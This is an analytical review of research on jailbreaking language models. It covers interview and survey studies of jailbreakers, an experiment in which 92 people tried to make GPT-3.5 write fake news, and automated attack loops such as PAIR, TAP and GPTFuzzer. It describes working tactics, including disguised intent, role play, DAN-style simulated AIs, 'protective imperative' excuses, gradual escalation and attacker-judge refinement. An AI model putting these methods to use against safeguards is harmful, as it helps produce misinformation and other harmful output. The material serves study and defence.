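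Some of the strategies are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. Stylizing also helps with harmless tasks, and Socratic questioning is used to look for prejudice in answers that the model may give readily. The interviews also revealed tactics that collections of forum prompts tend to miss, because a saved prompt does not show that its author resent it twenty times, worked up to it over several messages or had the model suggest improvements. Yu and colleagues coded finished texts, which is probably why their ten patterns include nothing like scattershot or meta-prompting.

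### Techniques expire before strategies

Participants saw developers close off attacks from week to week during the study. One recalled that the standard form of prompt injection did not seem to work at all on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether that attack had lasted only from early to late 2022. Inie and colleagues conclude that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. A developer can train a model to recognise a particular persona or phrase, but stopping it from responding to fiction or persuasion in general is much harder.

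The interviews alone are weak evidence for this, since they covered only two months and nobody retested the attacks. The participants were also confident in their skills, and one professional could not recall his team ever failing. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that paraphrasing restored some of the effect of expired forum prompts.

Community prompts also had little success in *PrompTrend* (2025), a system that tracks attacks shared online. It first found 42.9% of its jailbreaks on Discord, and those succeeded in 2.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for prompts from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. These low rates could mean that the prompts had expired or that many never worked.

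Because strategies keep working longer than individual prompts, a program that automates attacks is better off storing strategies and writing new wording each time than storing successful prompts. Some strategies may also last longer than others. One participant predicted that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast those that order the model to ignore its instructions.

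Meta-prompting is relevant to automation because the model already does part of the attacker's work. One participant would ask a model what it would say if a restriction did not apply. Another would point out how the model's answer differed from the one he wanted, and ask what request would have produced the answer he wanted. Attacker models in later automated systems do something very similar. The participants still chose the goal, judged each reply and decided when to stop. Inie and colleagues doubt that a machine could take over all of this work, because participants relied heavily on intuition and experience that they found hard to put into words.

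### Who the sample leaves out

Of the 28 participants, 24 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to take part. The researchers suggest that the activity appeals less to women because it involves tinkering, but they leave the question to future research.

The study recruited participants through public discussion, so it missed people who keep their attacks private, and malicious attackers have the most reason to do that. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. The finding of non-malicious intent therefore reflects how people who share jailbreaks openly explain their own motives, and it is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general.

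Later reporting shows a larger and more commercial scene. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a report from the threat-intelligence service Open Measures, which found people discovering jailbreaks on 4chan, developing them together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported that a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok.

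Legitimate jailbreaking has grown as well. Το Βήμα's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on interviews in the Guardian, reports that one man in California runs a group of nearly 9,000 jailbreakers. It also reports that Valen Tagliabue, a jailbreaker who specialises in emotional manipulation, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore the limits of Claude. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, based on the same interviews, recounts that Tagliabue was euphoric after one success and in tears the next day. It lists safety, curiosity, irritation with companies' filters and "darker" reasons among jailbreakers' motives.

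Another motive is to unmask automated accounts. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who try to jailbreak accounts they suspect are run by a language model, hoping that an odd reply will reveal that the account is automated. The paper treats this as a form of resistance to misinformation, though the example it illustrates is an unverified screenshot.

The study's age also limits it. Inie and colleagues published the final version in January 2025, and by then many of the techniques they had seen no longer worked on the most popular models. They point out that later taxonomies contain mostly the same categories and take this as confirmation of their own. The agreement supports their taxonomy somewhat, but many of the later studies drew on the same online communities, so they could easily have missed the same things.

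### How many ordinary users try

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed ordinary users instead of enthusiasts. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of them completed the main survey with usable answers.

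The survey avoided the word "jailbreak", since people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term. It asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the respondent had ever tried to make it do the task anyway. Of the 834 people the percentages cover, 13.7% had deliberately done this once and 14.0% several times.

Those figures understate how readily people try to get around refusals, because 58% of the 834 had never encountered one. Of the 351 who had, 231 (about two thirds) had tried. Men were about twice as likely as women to report trying (32% against 16%), so the gender imbalance among Inie and colleagues' participants may partly reflect who tries to get around refusals, as well as who agrees to be interviewed.

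Entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and getting a specific piece of information were almost equally common motives. The first two match the fun and curiosity described in the interviews. The third is largely missing from Inie and colleagues' account, perhaps because people who attack models as a hobby care more about whether they can get an answer than about the answer itself. Many ordinary users see a refusal as just an obstacle. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

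Grosse and Ebert use "jailbreaking" for all of this but ask whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description. Their doubt is justified because the survey did not establish what people typed, whether the request was harmful or whether the attempt worked, so it counts someone who politely rephrased a question along with someone who pasted in a long role play. The results show that deliberately pushing past a refusal is common, but not how common skilled or harmful jailbreaking is.

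Records of actual conversations avoid the problem of self-report. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects 609 conversations that Korean users posted as screenshots on a fan forum for Luda, a social chatbot with the persona of a female college student. Luda became popular in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, so the conversations are older than Inie and colleagues' interviews, although the paper was published later.

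Three annotators had labelled each conversation by the user's apparent purpose:

| Purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, only casual conversation | 300 |
| Technical tests | 109 |
| Societal issues, to see how the chatbot reacts | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

Taming means shaping the chatbot's behaviour to suit the user, often sexually. It has no close counterpart in Inie and colleagues' list of motives, which suggests that people attack companion chatbots for different reasons than they attack general assistants. Choi and colleagues present the collection as a record of jailbreak attempts, but nearly half of it is labelled "no test". The conversations also come from users who chose to show them off, so the collection has the same bias as the interviews.

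Intent is hard to judge even from a full conversation. The annotators agreed only moderately about users' purposes (Fleiss's kappa was 0.604), and GPT-4 matched their labels 38.1% of the time. GPT-4 tended to label conversations as tests when the annotators had labeled them as ordinary chat. A developer who used such a model to detect jailbreakers would flag many people who were only chatting.

### From craft to search problem

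By 2026, red teaming had become an academic specialty with its own datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, all had computer science backgrounds, and only three worked in industry. Some took up red teaming after seeing users post jailbreaks online, and others came to it through competitions, legal requirements or an interest in making models safer.

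Unlike the alchemists, 20 of the 22 treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the task is to find the prompts that work among an enormous space of possible ones. They judged a method by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered and how varied its prompts were. One researcher disliked how much of the field came down to rewriting prompts, which he thought contributed little technically.

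This way of thinking suits automation, but it narrows what researchers study. Nineteen of the researchers studied only single-turn attacks, although several recognised that a conversation can succeed where one message fails. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the field therefore neglects who is using a model, in what setting and over how long a conversation. Their sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because they recruited people who had published datasets or papers, starting with the most downloaded and cited.

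The instructions that attackers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others contained hundreds of words of rules, definitions and examples.

To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and had a language model rewrite each to target one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacker model wrote and refined 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers used them against five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, which another model judged.

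| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Target harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition draws a boundary and may prompt a refusal. The experiment cannot confirm this, because whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, and any other difference between the originals could explain the result. The researchers did vary the kind of harm and the level of detail directly, so those results are firmer. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31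 for changing the target model.

A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily make the exercise more useful. On GLM-5.2, the largest open model they tested, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only that broad area and about 5% of the time when the instructions were more precise. Attackers with broad instructions can drift towards milder content, which the model is more likely to produce, and the success rate counts mild and grave harms equally.

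The attackers in this experiment were language models, so it is unknown whether people would respond similarly to the same wording. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run such studies with people. Their results still make it harder to compare human and automated red teaming, because equally skilled attackers may find different weaknesses if their instructions differ.

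## An experiment in which 92 people tried to jailbreak ChatGPT

Yu and colleagues compared how beginners and experienced attackers did on the same request. They gave 92 people one forbidden request and one model, recorded every prompt and reply, and let half of the participants use ChatGPT as a helper as well as a target. Inie and colleagues' interviews could not support this comparison because the people they interviewed had chosen their own targets.

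### Participants and task

Yu and colleagues recruited 50 men and 42 women through social media and word of mouth. Fifty-nine were between 18 and 25, and nine were over 35. All had used ChatGPT before.

Before the experiment, each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called those who answered 1 to 5 novices and those who answered 6 to 10 experts, and balanced the sample to include 46 of each. Few people chose 8 or higher, and the "experts" included people with far less experience than most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees.

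The researchers then had half of the novices and half of the experts write prompts unaided, and let the others ask ChatGPT for help. This two-by-two design produced four groups of 23. Yu and colleagues say that prior knowledge was similar across the paired groups, but they don't say that they assigned people at random.

Every participant tried to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The idea came from the first known arrest for using ChatGPT to create fake news, which took place in China. Participants could not change the malicious query, but they could add whatever they liked to it. They had unlimited tries and could stop whenever they wanted. The researchers told them to start a new conversation for each try, so that earlier exchanges would not affect later ones. Everyone who finished received a $15 gift card.

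The researchers explained what a jailbreak prompt was but gave no examples, because examples might have steered what people wrote. The lack of examples probably made the task harder. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes an exercise in which people tested a model for prejudice against their own group. The participants found generic templates helpful but would have preferred to see prompts that had worked for others.

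### Experts scored higher, but many novices succeeded

Annotators rated the replies on the same scale used for the forum prompts, from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer. Each participant received two scores. Maximum gain is the highest rating among their replies, and accumulated success is the sum of all their ratings. Someone whose five tries were rated 0, 0, 1, 3 and 2 would have a maximum gain of 3 and an accumulated success of 6.

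Experts were more likely than novices to reach a maximum of 2 or 3, and their totals were generally higher. Some novices got only refusals, but many succeeded, including some who worked without AI help. Yu and colleagues conclude that ordinary users can write working jailbreak prompts. The experiment supports this well, because the conclusion requires only that some novices succeeded.

The size of the experts' advantage is less certain, because Yu and colleagues present it in charts and report no significance test. Neither score takes account of how many tries a person made, and more tries can raise a maximum score but not lower it. The sessions produced 766 failed attempts, more than eight per participant. Persistence alone can produce successes. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of a set of unchanged requests, and a fairly strict judge model found at least one success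 for half of the requests. If the experts in Yu and colleagues' study enjoyed the task more and kept at it longer, some of their lead came from the extra attempts.

The accumulated success score depends even more on persistence. Ten nearly empty replies add up to 10 points, while three detailed fake news stories add up to 9. Yu and colleagues meant the score to identify advanced attackers who succeeded in several different ways, but sending one good prompt repeatedly would raise it just as much.

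The expertise ratings are also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that the ratings must still be meaningful, since the two groups behaved differently and had different success rates. That is reasonable, although the ratings may have measured confidence or interest as well as knowledge.

### What novices and experts tried

The researchers read all the attempts, drafted codes independently and revised them until they agreed. The resulting codebook has three themes and eight codes.

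| Theme | Code | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query | Initial direct input | Sends the malicious query alone |
| Direct query | Minimal modification | Adds a short instruction, such as to override the restrictions |
| Resembling existing prompts | Disguised intent | Gives an acceptable-sounding reason for the request |
| Resembling existing prompts | Role play | Sets up a character or a fictional scene |
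| Resembling existing prompts | Virtual AI simulation | Has the model imitate an AI with different rules |
| AI-assisted design | Model as co-designer | Asks ChatGPT for all or part of a prompt |
| AI-assisted design | Model for prompt engineering | Has ChatGPT reword a draft |
| AI-assisted design | Model as proxy | Has ChatGPT conduct the attack |

Novices usually began by sending the malicious query on its own. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried this, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. These refusals provide a baseline that the researchers' tests of forum prompts lacked. If at least 50 independent tries all fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 6%, so the prompts that later worked must have done so mostly because of the text that participants added.

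After being refused, 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions. These attempts failed too. (Yu and colleagues call these 21 people a majority of the novices, but they are 46% of them. They are a majority only of the 39 who had asked directly.)

Most experts skipped this stage and imitated known jailbreak prompts. They often reused details such as the claim to be testing how a model handles controversial topics, or the names of famous simulated AIs like DAN. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3%, did this. But 41 of the 46 experts is 89.1%, and no whole number out of 46 gives 95.3%. The percentage would be right for a group of 43, so either it is a mistake or the researchers left out three experts without saying so.

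Imitating experts is a sensible way to attack a model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared experts' combinations of techniques with random combinations of the same techniques, and the experts' combinations had a higher average success rate on every model. The experts kept to a small set of techniques that each improved the odds. On the two models that were easiest to jailbreak, experts and random search did well and badly in the same subject areas, so expertise made the attacks more reliable but did not uncover different weaknesses.

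People also seem to copy selectively. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model that guards their imaginary money and try to trick the models that guard other people's. Each player can read every attack on their own account. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. They rarely reused attacks that had almost worked. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others, and little from newcomers. These attacks were prompt injections, and the game rewarded them, but the result is consistent with active attackers reusing what works.

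The novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment also came up with disguised intent, role play and simulated AIs, apparently without copying them. Their prompts were more varied than the experts', and the researchers suggest this was because the novices had seen fewer examples.

One of the novices' ideas was new to the researchers, who named it "Protective Imperative" and classed it as a form of disguised intent. The user claims that the forbidden text will keep somebody safe. In one version, the user claims to be in danger and to need the text to escape. In another, the user asks for a sample of harmful material, saying they want to learn to recognise it. Every participant who tried this pattern got at least one detailed answer.

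That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers do not say how many people tried the pattern or how often it failed before it worked. The pattern may also suit this particular request, since teachers and journalists do sometimes need examples of fake news, and a model that refuses everyone who gives that reason will also refuse them. Among the forum prompts, disguised intent worked far better for misinformation than for explicit content, where an innocent explanation is harder to invent.

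The novices often disguised their intent, which forum users rarely did. People who have never read a jailbreak forum are more likely to make up an excuse, as they might with a person, than to invent an unrestricted AI persona. If a defence were trained mainly on forum prompts, its training data would contain few such excuses.

Yu and colleagues time-stamped the prompts but do not report how people's success changed over a session, so their study does not show how quickly novices improve. The participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* struggled at first, then learned quickly once an attempt had worked. They then tended to keep the successful framing and change the roles or the setting, much as Yu and colleagues' experts reused familiar prompts.

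### Three ways to use ChatGPT as a helper

Forty-six participants were allowed AI help, but the AI helping them had also been trained to refuse. Nine of them asked ChatGPT outright to write a prompt that would produce a fake news story, and it refused, just as it refused people who asked for the story itself.

Others had more success asking ChatGPT only for a possible excuse or an imaginary situation, then building the prompt themselves. Yu and colleagues call this "Model as Co-Designer". In one case on the project page, a participant presented the question as part of learning about the law. ChatGPT supplied usable ideas, some of which were already common in existing jailbreak prompts. Prompts built from these ideas worked about as well as other prompts of the same kind, so the main benefit was that people didn't have to think of the ideas themselves.

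Participants also used ChatGPT to edit their prompts. They wrote a draft and asked ChatGPT to make it sound more innocent, sometimes adding that it should treat the draft purely as text and ignore the request inside. Seven people wanted their prompts made more complicated because they believed complexity helped. At least one edited prompt produced a detailed fake news story, but Yu and colleagues do not compare the drafts with the edited versions, so it is unclear how much the editing helped. In their tests of forum prompts, length correlated only weakly with success.

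One participant went further and had ChatGPT conduct the attack. The participant described the exercise to ChatGPT as a word game, passed its messages to the target model, and reported the target's replies back so that ChatGPT could change its approach. Calling the exercise a word game was itself a disguised-intent jailbreak, needed to get ChatGPT to cooperate. The participant mostly carried messages between two models, which a short program can do, and Yu and colleagues later automated the process.

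The researchers point out that these approaches required more knowledge of language models than most of the others. To get help from ChatGPT, a participant had to work out which parts of the job it would do. An assistant without safety training would remove that obstacle, but the experiment did not test one.

### Did the help make a difference?

Yu and colleagues compared the maximum gain of the 46 people who could use AI help with that of the 46 who could not. They used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the amount that chance would typically produce, and got *t* = −1.4373 with a reported *p*-value of 0.1159. This *p*-value was above their threshold of 0.1, so the difference was not statistically significant.

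The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two averages were equal, but the paper describes it as the probability that they are equal. The reported value of 0.1159 is also wrong. With 92 people in two groups, the test has 90 degrees of freedom (the number of people minus the two estimated averages), and a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.15. The two-sided value for this *t* would be above 0.1159 at any sample size.

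The result is still not significant at the 0.1 level after the correction, but a different test could change that. If the researchers subtracted the groups in the order they name them, the minus sign means that people with AI help scored higher. A one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit, would then give a p-value of about 0.08, which is significant at that level. Switching tests after seeing the data would be wrong, but a finding that depends on this choice is weak evidence in either direction.

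The size of the effect is more informative than the verdict. For two groups of 46, the difference in standard deviations is

*d* = |*t*| × √(1/46 + 1/46) = 1.4373 × 0.2085 ≈ 0.30.

An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.71, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a fairly large benefit.

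The experiment was also too small to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To have 80% power at the 0.1 level, the experiment would need an effect of about

(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.2085 ≈ 0.52,

where 1.645 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 0.1 level and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. If the true effect were 0.30, this test would miss it more often than not, since its power would be only about 40%. Detecting such an effect with 80% power would take about 138 people in each group, three times as many as took part.

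Several features of the design may also have made a benefit harder to detect. Participants in the assisted groups could use ChatGPT but did not have to, so the test measures the effect of being allowed to use it, which is smaller than the effect of using it if some people ignored the offer. Maximum gain cannot exceed 3, so anyone who could reach 3 alone had no room to improve. The test also pooled novices and experts, which added the difference between them to the noise. An analysis that used the two-by-two design would have removed some of that noise and could have shown whether novices gained more from help than experts did.

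Yu and colleagues caution that their result does not mean AI is useless for jailbreaking. They explain the result by arguing that successful attacks do not depend heavily on AI help, and point out that people without help also did well. It is true and important that people did well without help, but this does not explain the result, because people can succeed without help and still do better with it, and an experiment of this size cannot rule that out.

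### Survey answers and two suggested tactics

After the experiment, the researchers invited participants to write down any thoughts about jailbreaking. Of the 92, 33 were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated into harmful behaviour, and eight said they trusted such models less as a result. Fifty-three said that stronger security and regulation were urgently needed. Because the survey was open-ended, these counts include only people who thought to mention each point, and more might have agreed if asked directly.

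Participants also suggested two tactics that nobody had tried. One was to make the model choose between the malicious query and a much worse one, in the hope that it would answer the milder query. The other was to start with a harmless request and move towards the forbidden one in small steps.

Yu and colleagues briefly tested the forced choice and the gradual approach and found them less effective. The model refused both requests in the forced choice, perhaps because the worse one made the whole message more likely to trigger its safeguards. The gradual approach stopped working once the requests became more malicious. Participants had to start a new conversation for each try, which may explain why none of them had attempted the gradual approach during the sessions.

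Later evidence suggests that the researchers dismissed the gradual tactic too soon. GeekWire reports on a study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, in which researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated drug. Common persuasion techniques raised compliance from 33% to 72%. After the model had agreed to something small, it complied with either request every time. The requests were mild and the model was small, but the results show that a short test on GPT-3.5 could not settle whether the gradual tactic works.

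### One easy request and one old model

The experiment's request was probably easier than most, since misinformation had been the easiest content to obtain with the forum prompts. The request also named no topic or victim, so a model could satisfy it with a harmless invention. Someone who can get a generic fake news story might still fail to get working malware. The target, GPT-3.5, was also weak even then, since GPT-4 resisted the forum prompts better.

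Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes a follow-up to the persuasion study in which the effects were much weaker on newer models, although most still responded to some degree. Simple approaches still work, however. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model tested, was a single persuasive rewording of the request.

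Some of the findings about behaviour held up in a different setting. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included producing harmful information, showing bias and revealing a hidden word. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6%). Plain requests worked in only 7 of 110 conversations, which fits the failure of direct queries in the earlier experiment.

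The students also often presented the request as part of something harmless, such as academic research. More of them used this technique than any other (36 of the 48), and it was the only one that succeeded at least once on every task. Gradual escalation did better than Yu and colleagues' brief test suggests, succeeding in 12 of the 36 conversations that relied on it alone. Giarrusso and colleagues did not compare novices with experts or test AI help, so their results support the account of what people try but cannot confirm the comparisons between groups.

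Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* makes a stronger claim about novices. In a university contest, 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from chatbots, and 53 of the prompts gave similar results when researchers tried them on several models. The contestants' strategies included role play, hypothetical scenarios and a claimed research purpose, which also appear in Yu and colleagues' codebook. But people entered only prompts that had worked, and a chatbot may give a biased answer even if no safeguard fails. The contest therefore shows that ordinary users can find bias, but it provides little evidence of how well they can overcome refusals.

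No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between people who write jailbreak prompts with AI help and those who write without it. The closest is *PersonaTeaming* (2026), in which 11 professionals who test AI systems worked first unaided and then with two kinds of AI-generated suggestions. The study was designed to learn how such a tool could support them. It had no separate group that continued without help, so any improvement between sessions could have come from practice.

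*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from another field, gives some idea of what a larger test might find. Biology novices answered difficult questions, some using several language models and others only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. The study did not test jailbreak writing, and ease of access was self-reported, but it suggests that many people using 2025 models seldom found refusals a serious obstacle.

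The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the novices were not getting the best from the models. The participants who had ChatGPT's help with their jailbreak prompts may not have gotten the best from it either, since only one of them let it run the attack.

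## An AI assistant that rewrites failed prompts

One participant in the experiment let ChatGPT conduct the attack and only carried messages between it and the target. Yu and colleagues automated that participant's role with a program. An assistant model revises a failed prompt, and the program tries the new version on the target, repeating this until the target complies or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

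### Three changes and a score

The program needs a way to change prompts and a way to tell whether a change helped. Yu and colleagues chose three kinds of change based on their earlier results.

| Change | Where the idea came from | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing that the model must not refuse | The ablation of the forum prompt AIM, whose success rate fell by almost half without this component | Fewer refusals |
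| Obscuring the sensitive content | Participants who had ChatGPT reword their drafts to sound innocent | Fewer refusals |
| Demanding detail | The same ablation, in which the most harmful answers became less specific without this demand | More harmful answers |

The additions started as sentences of these kinds that the researchers took from existing jailbreak prompts. The assistant paraphrased them repeatedly to make them more detailed and more innocent-looking.

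A second model rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues preferred this to standard text-analysis tools, which mostly detect narrower qualities such as toxicity. They also expected the second model to judge harm much as the target model did, because developers had probably trained both on similar policies. That similarity could be a weakness, because the same disguise might cause both models to miss the harm.

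The program works as follows:

1. Take a prompt that failed.
2. Have the assistant apply one of the three changes.
3. Send the new prompt to the target.
4. Have the judge score the reply.
5. Stop if the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, use the score to guide the next change, for up to 100 tries.

Suppose a developer has told a model never to name the banana, and a user's plain request for the name of the long yellow fruit has failed. The assistant first adds a demand for an answer. The target declines again, and the judge gives the reply a 1. The assistant then obscures the request by turning it into a question about packing a lunch box. The target describes a soft fruit with a thick peel but leaves out the name, and the judge gives the reply a 5. Finally, the assistant asks for a complete shopping-list entry with the product's name and usual price. The target writes "banana", the judge gives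 the reply a 10, and the program stops.

### What the 95% success rate means

Yu and colleagues ran the program on 766 failed prompts from their experiment, again asking GPT-3.5 for the same fake news story. It succeeded with 729 (95%). The other 37 still failed after 100 tries. They were all simple prompts of one or two sentences, from the stage when participants were asking more or less directly.

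The researchers conclude that these basic prompts need another device, such as a fictional frame. This is plausible, because none of the three changes adds a character or a story. In the ablation, AIM's immoral character had mattered about as much as its instruction never to refuse, but the program did not use that finding.

The success rate is less impressive given the number of tries. If each try independently had only a 3% chance of success, 100 tries would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The participants had each made about eight failed attempts in a whole session, and the program could make about twelve times that many tries on a single prompt.

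Yu and colleagues also had no baseline showing what would happen if the program simply resent each prompt, or reworded it without making any of the three changes. The participants' direct queries can't serve as that baseline. They all failed, but that is still compatible with a success rate of up to 6% per try, twice what the program needed. It would also have been useful to compare the program with one of the four forum prompts that worked on all three models, since sending that prompt a few times might have worked just as well.

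A lenient judge could produce the same result, because false successes also accumulate over 100 tries. Yu and colleagues do not say what score counted as a success or whether people checked the final answers.

The 766 prompts are not independent cases either. They should include at least 50 copies of the bare request, because that many participants sent it unaltered and got a refusal. Only 37 prompts failed in the end, so at least 13 of those copies must have succeeded. A short starting prompt therefore did not rule out success.

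The test therefore shows that a program, given enough tries, could get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story from almost any starting point. It leaves open whether the three changes caused this success, and whether the method would work for other requests or on stronger models.

### Three systems from 2023

Yu and colleagues describe automated jailbreaking as three choices: the starting prompt, the changes made to it, and the feedback that guides those changes. Three systems from 2023 make these choices differently. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which an attacker model revises its own prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) adds branching and pruning to PAIR to produce TAP. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) applies a software-testing technique to human-written jailbreak templates.

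| System | Starting prompt | Change | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' program | A person's failed prompt | One of three fixed kinds | A score from 1 to 10 |
| PAIR | The attacker's own first attempt | Free revision by the attacker | The target's reply and a verdict of success or failure |
| TAP | The attacker's own first attempts | Several revisions of each surviving prompt | A score from 0 to 10, which also decides which prompts survive |
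| GPTFuzzer | Templates written by people | One of several kinds of mutation | Success or failure, which affects which template comes next |

In PAIR, the attacker model receives the malicious query, a few examples, and instructions to use role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt and a short assessment of how this prompt improves on the last. The target answers without seeing earlier attempts. If the judge classifies the answer as a jailbreak, the search stops. Otherwise the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. In the banana example, the attacker would receive an answer that described the peel but withheld the name, and could design its next prompt around that instead of choosing from three fixed changes.

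PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with at most three tries in each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and compared it with ten popular forum templates.

| Target | PAIR's success rate | Average queries per success | Average success rate of forum templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
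| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 0% |

The figure of "twenty queries" in the title covers only the successes, which averaged more than twenty on both GPT models. PAIR still needed far fewer queries than a search for meaningless strings, which used about 256,000 per request and succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna. The comparison with forum templates favours PAIR, because the last column averages ten templates tried separately, whereas PAIR could try up to 90 prompts on each request. The judge classified none of Claude 2's replies as jailbreaks, although PAIR could make up to 9,000 queries across the 100 requests. This suggests that judges seldom misclassify a flat refusal as a jailbreak.

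PAIR's success also depended on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with the open model Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself, and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way and that its output was harder to keep in the required format. Safety training had also hindered participants who asked ChatGPT for help with a jailbreak.

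TAP replaces PAIR's separate conversations with a tree. In each round, the attacker writes *b* new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted off topic, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. TAP keeps the *w* highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process for up to *d* rounds, so it needs at most *b* × *w* × *d* queries. With *b* = 2 and *w* = 4, it sends at most eight prompts per round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, calls this a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. If *b* = 1 and nothing is pruned, TAP is the same as PAIR.

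In the banana example, TAP would discard a version that had turned into a question about apples before sending it to the target model. It would rank a version that got the model to describe the peel above one the model refused, and would start the next round from the higher-ranked version.

*Tree of Attacks* reports that branching raises the success rate and pruning saves queries. How much TAP improves on PAIR is uncertain. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) collected published results for both systems. In TAP's original tests on 50 requests, TAP succeeded on 84% against GPT-4 and PAIR on 39%. On HarmBench, a benchmark with 200 requests, the figures were 43.7% and 38.5%. The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because the requests, judges and model versions differed, but TAP's large advantage did not carry over to HarmBench.

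GPTFuzzer takes its name from fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs and keep the ones that reveal something new. Yu and colleagues cite the same technique as an inspiration. GPTFuzzer works with templates, which are jailbreak prompts with a gap for the malicious query:

1. Choose a template from the pool, balancing those that have led to successes against those that have had few tries.
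2. Have a language model mutate it, for instance by rephrasing or shortening it.
3. Insert the malicious query and send the result to the target.
4. Have a judge classify the reply, and add the new template to the pool if it worked.

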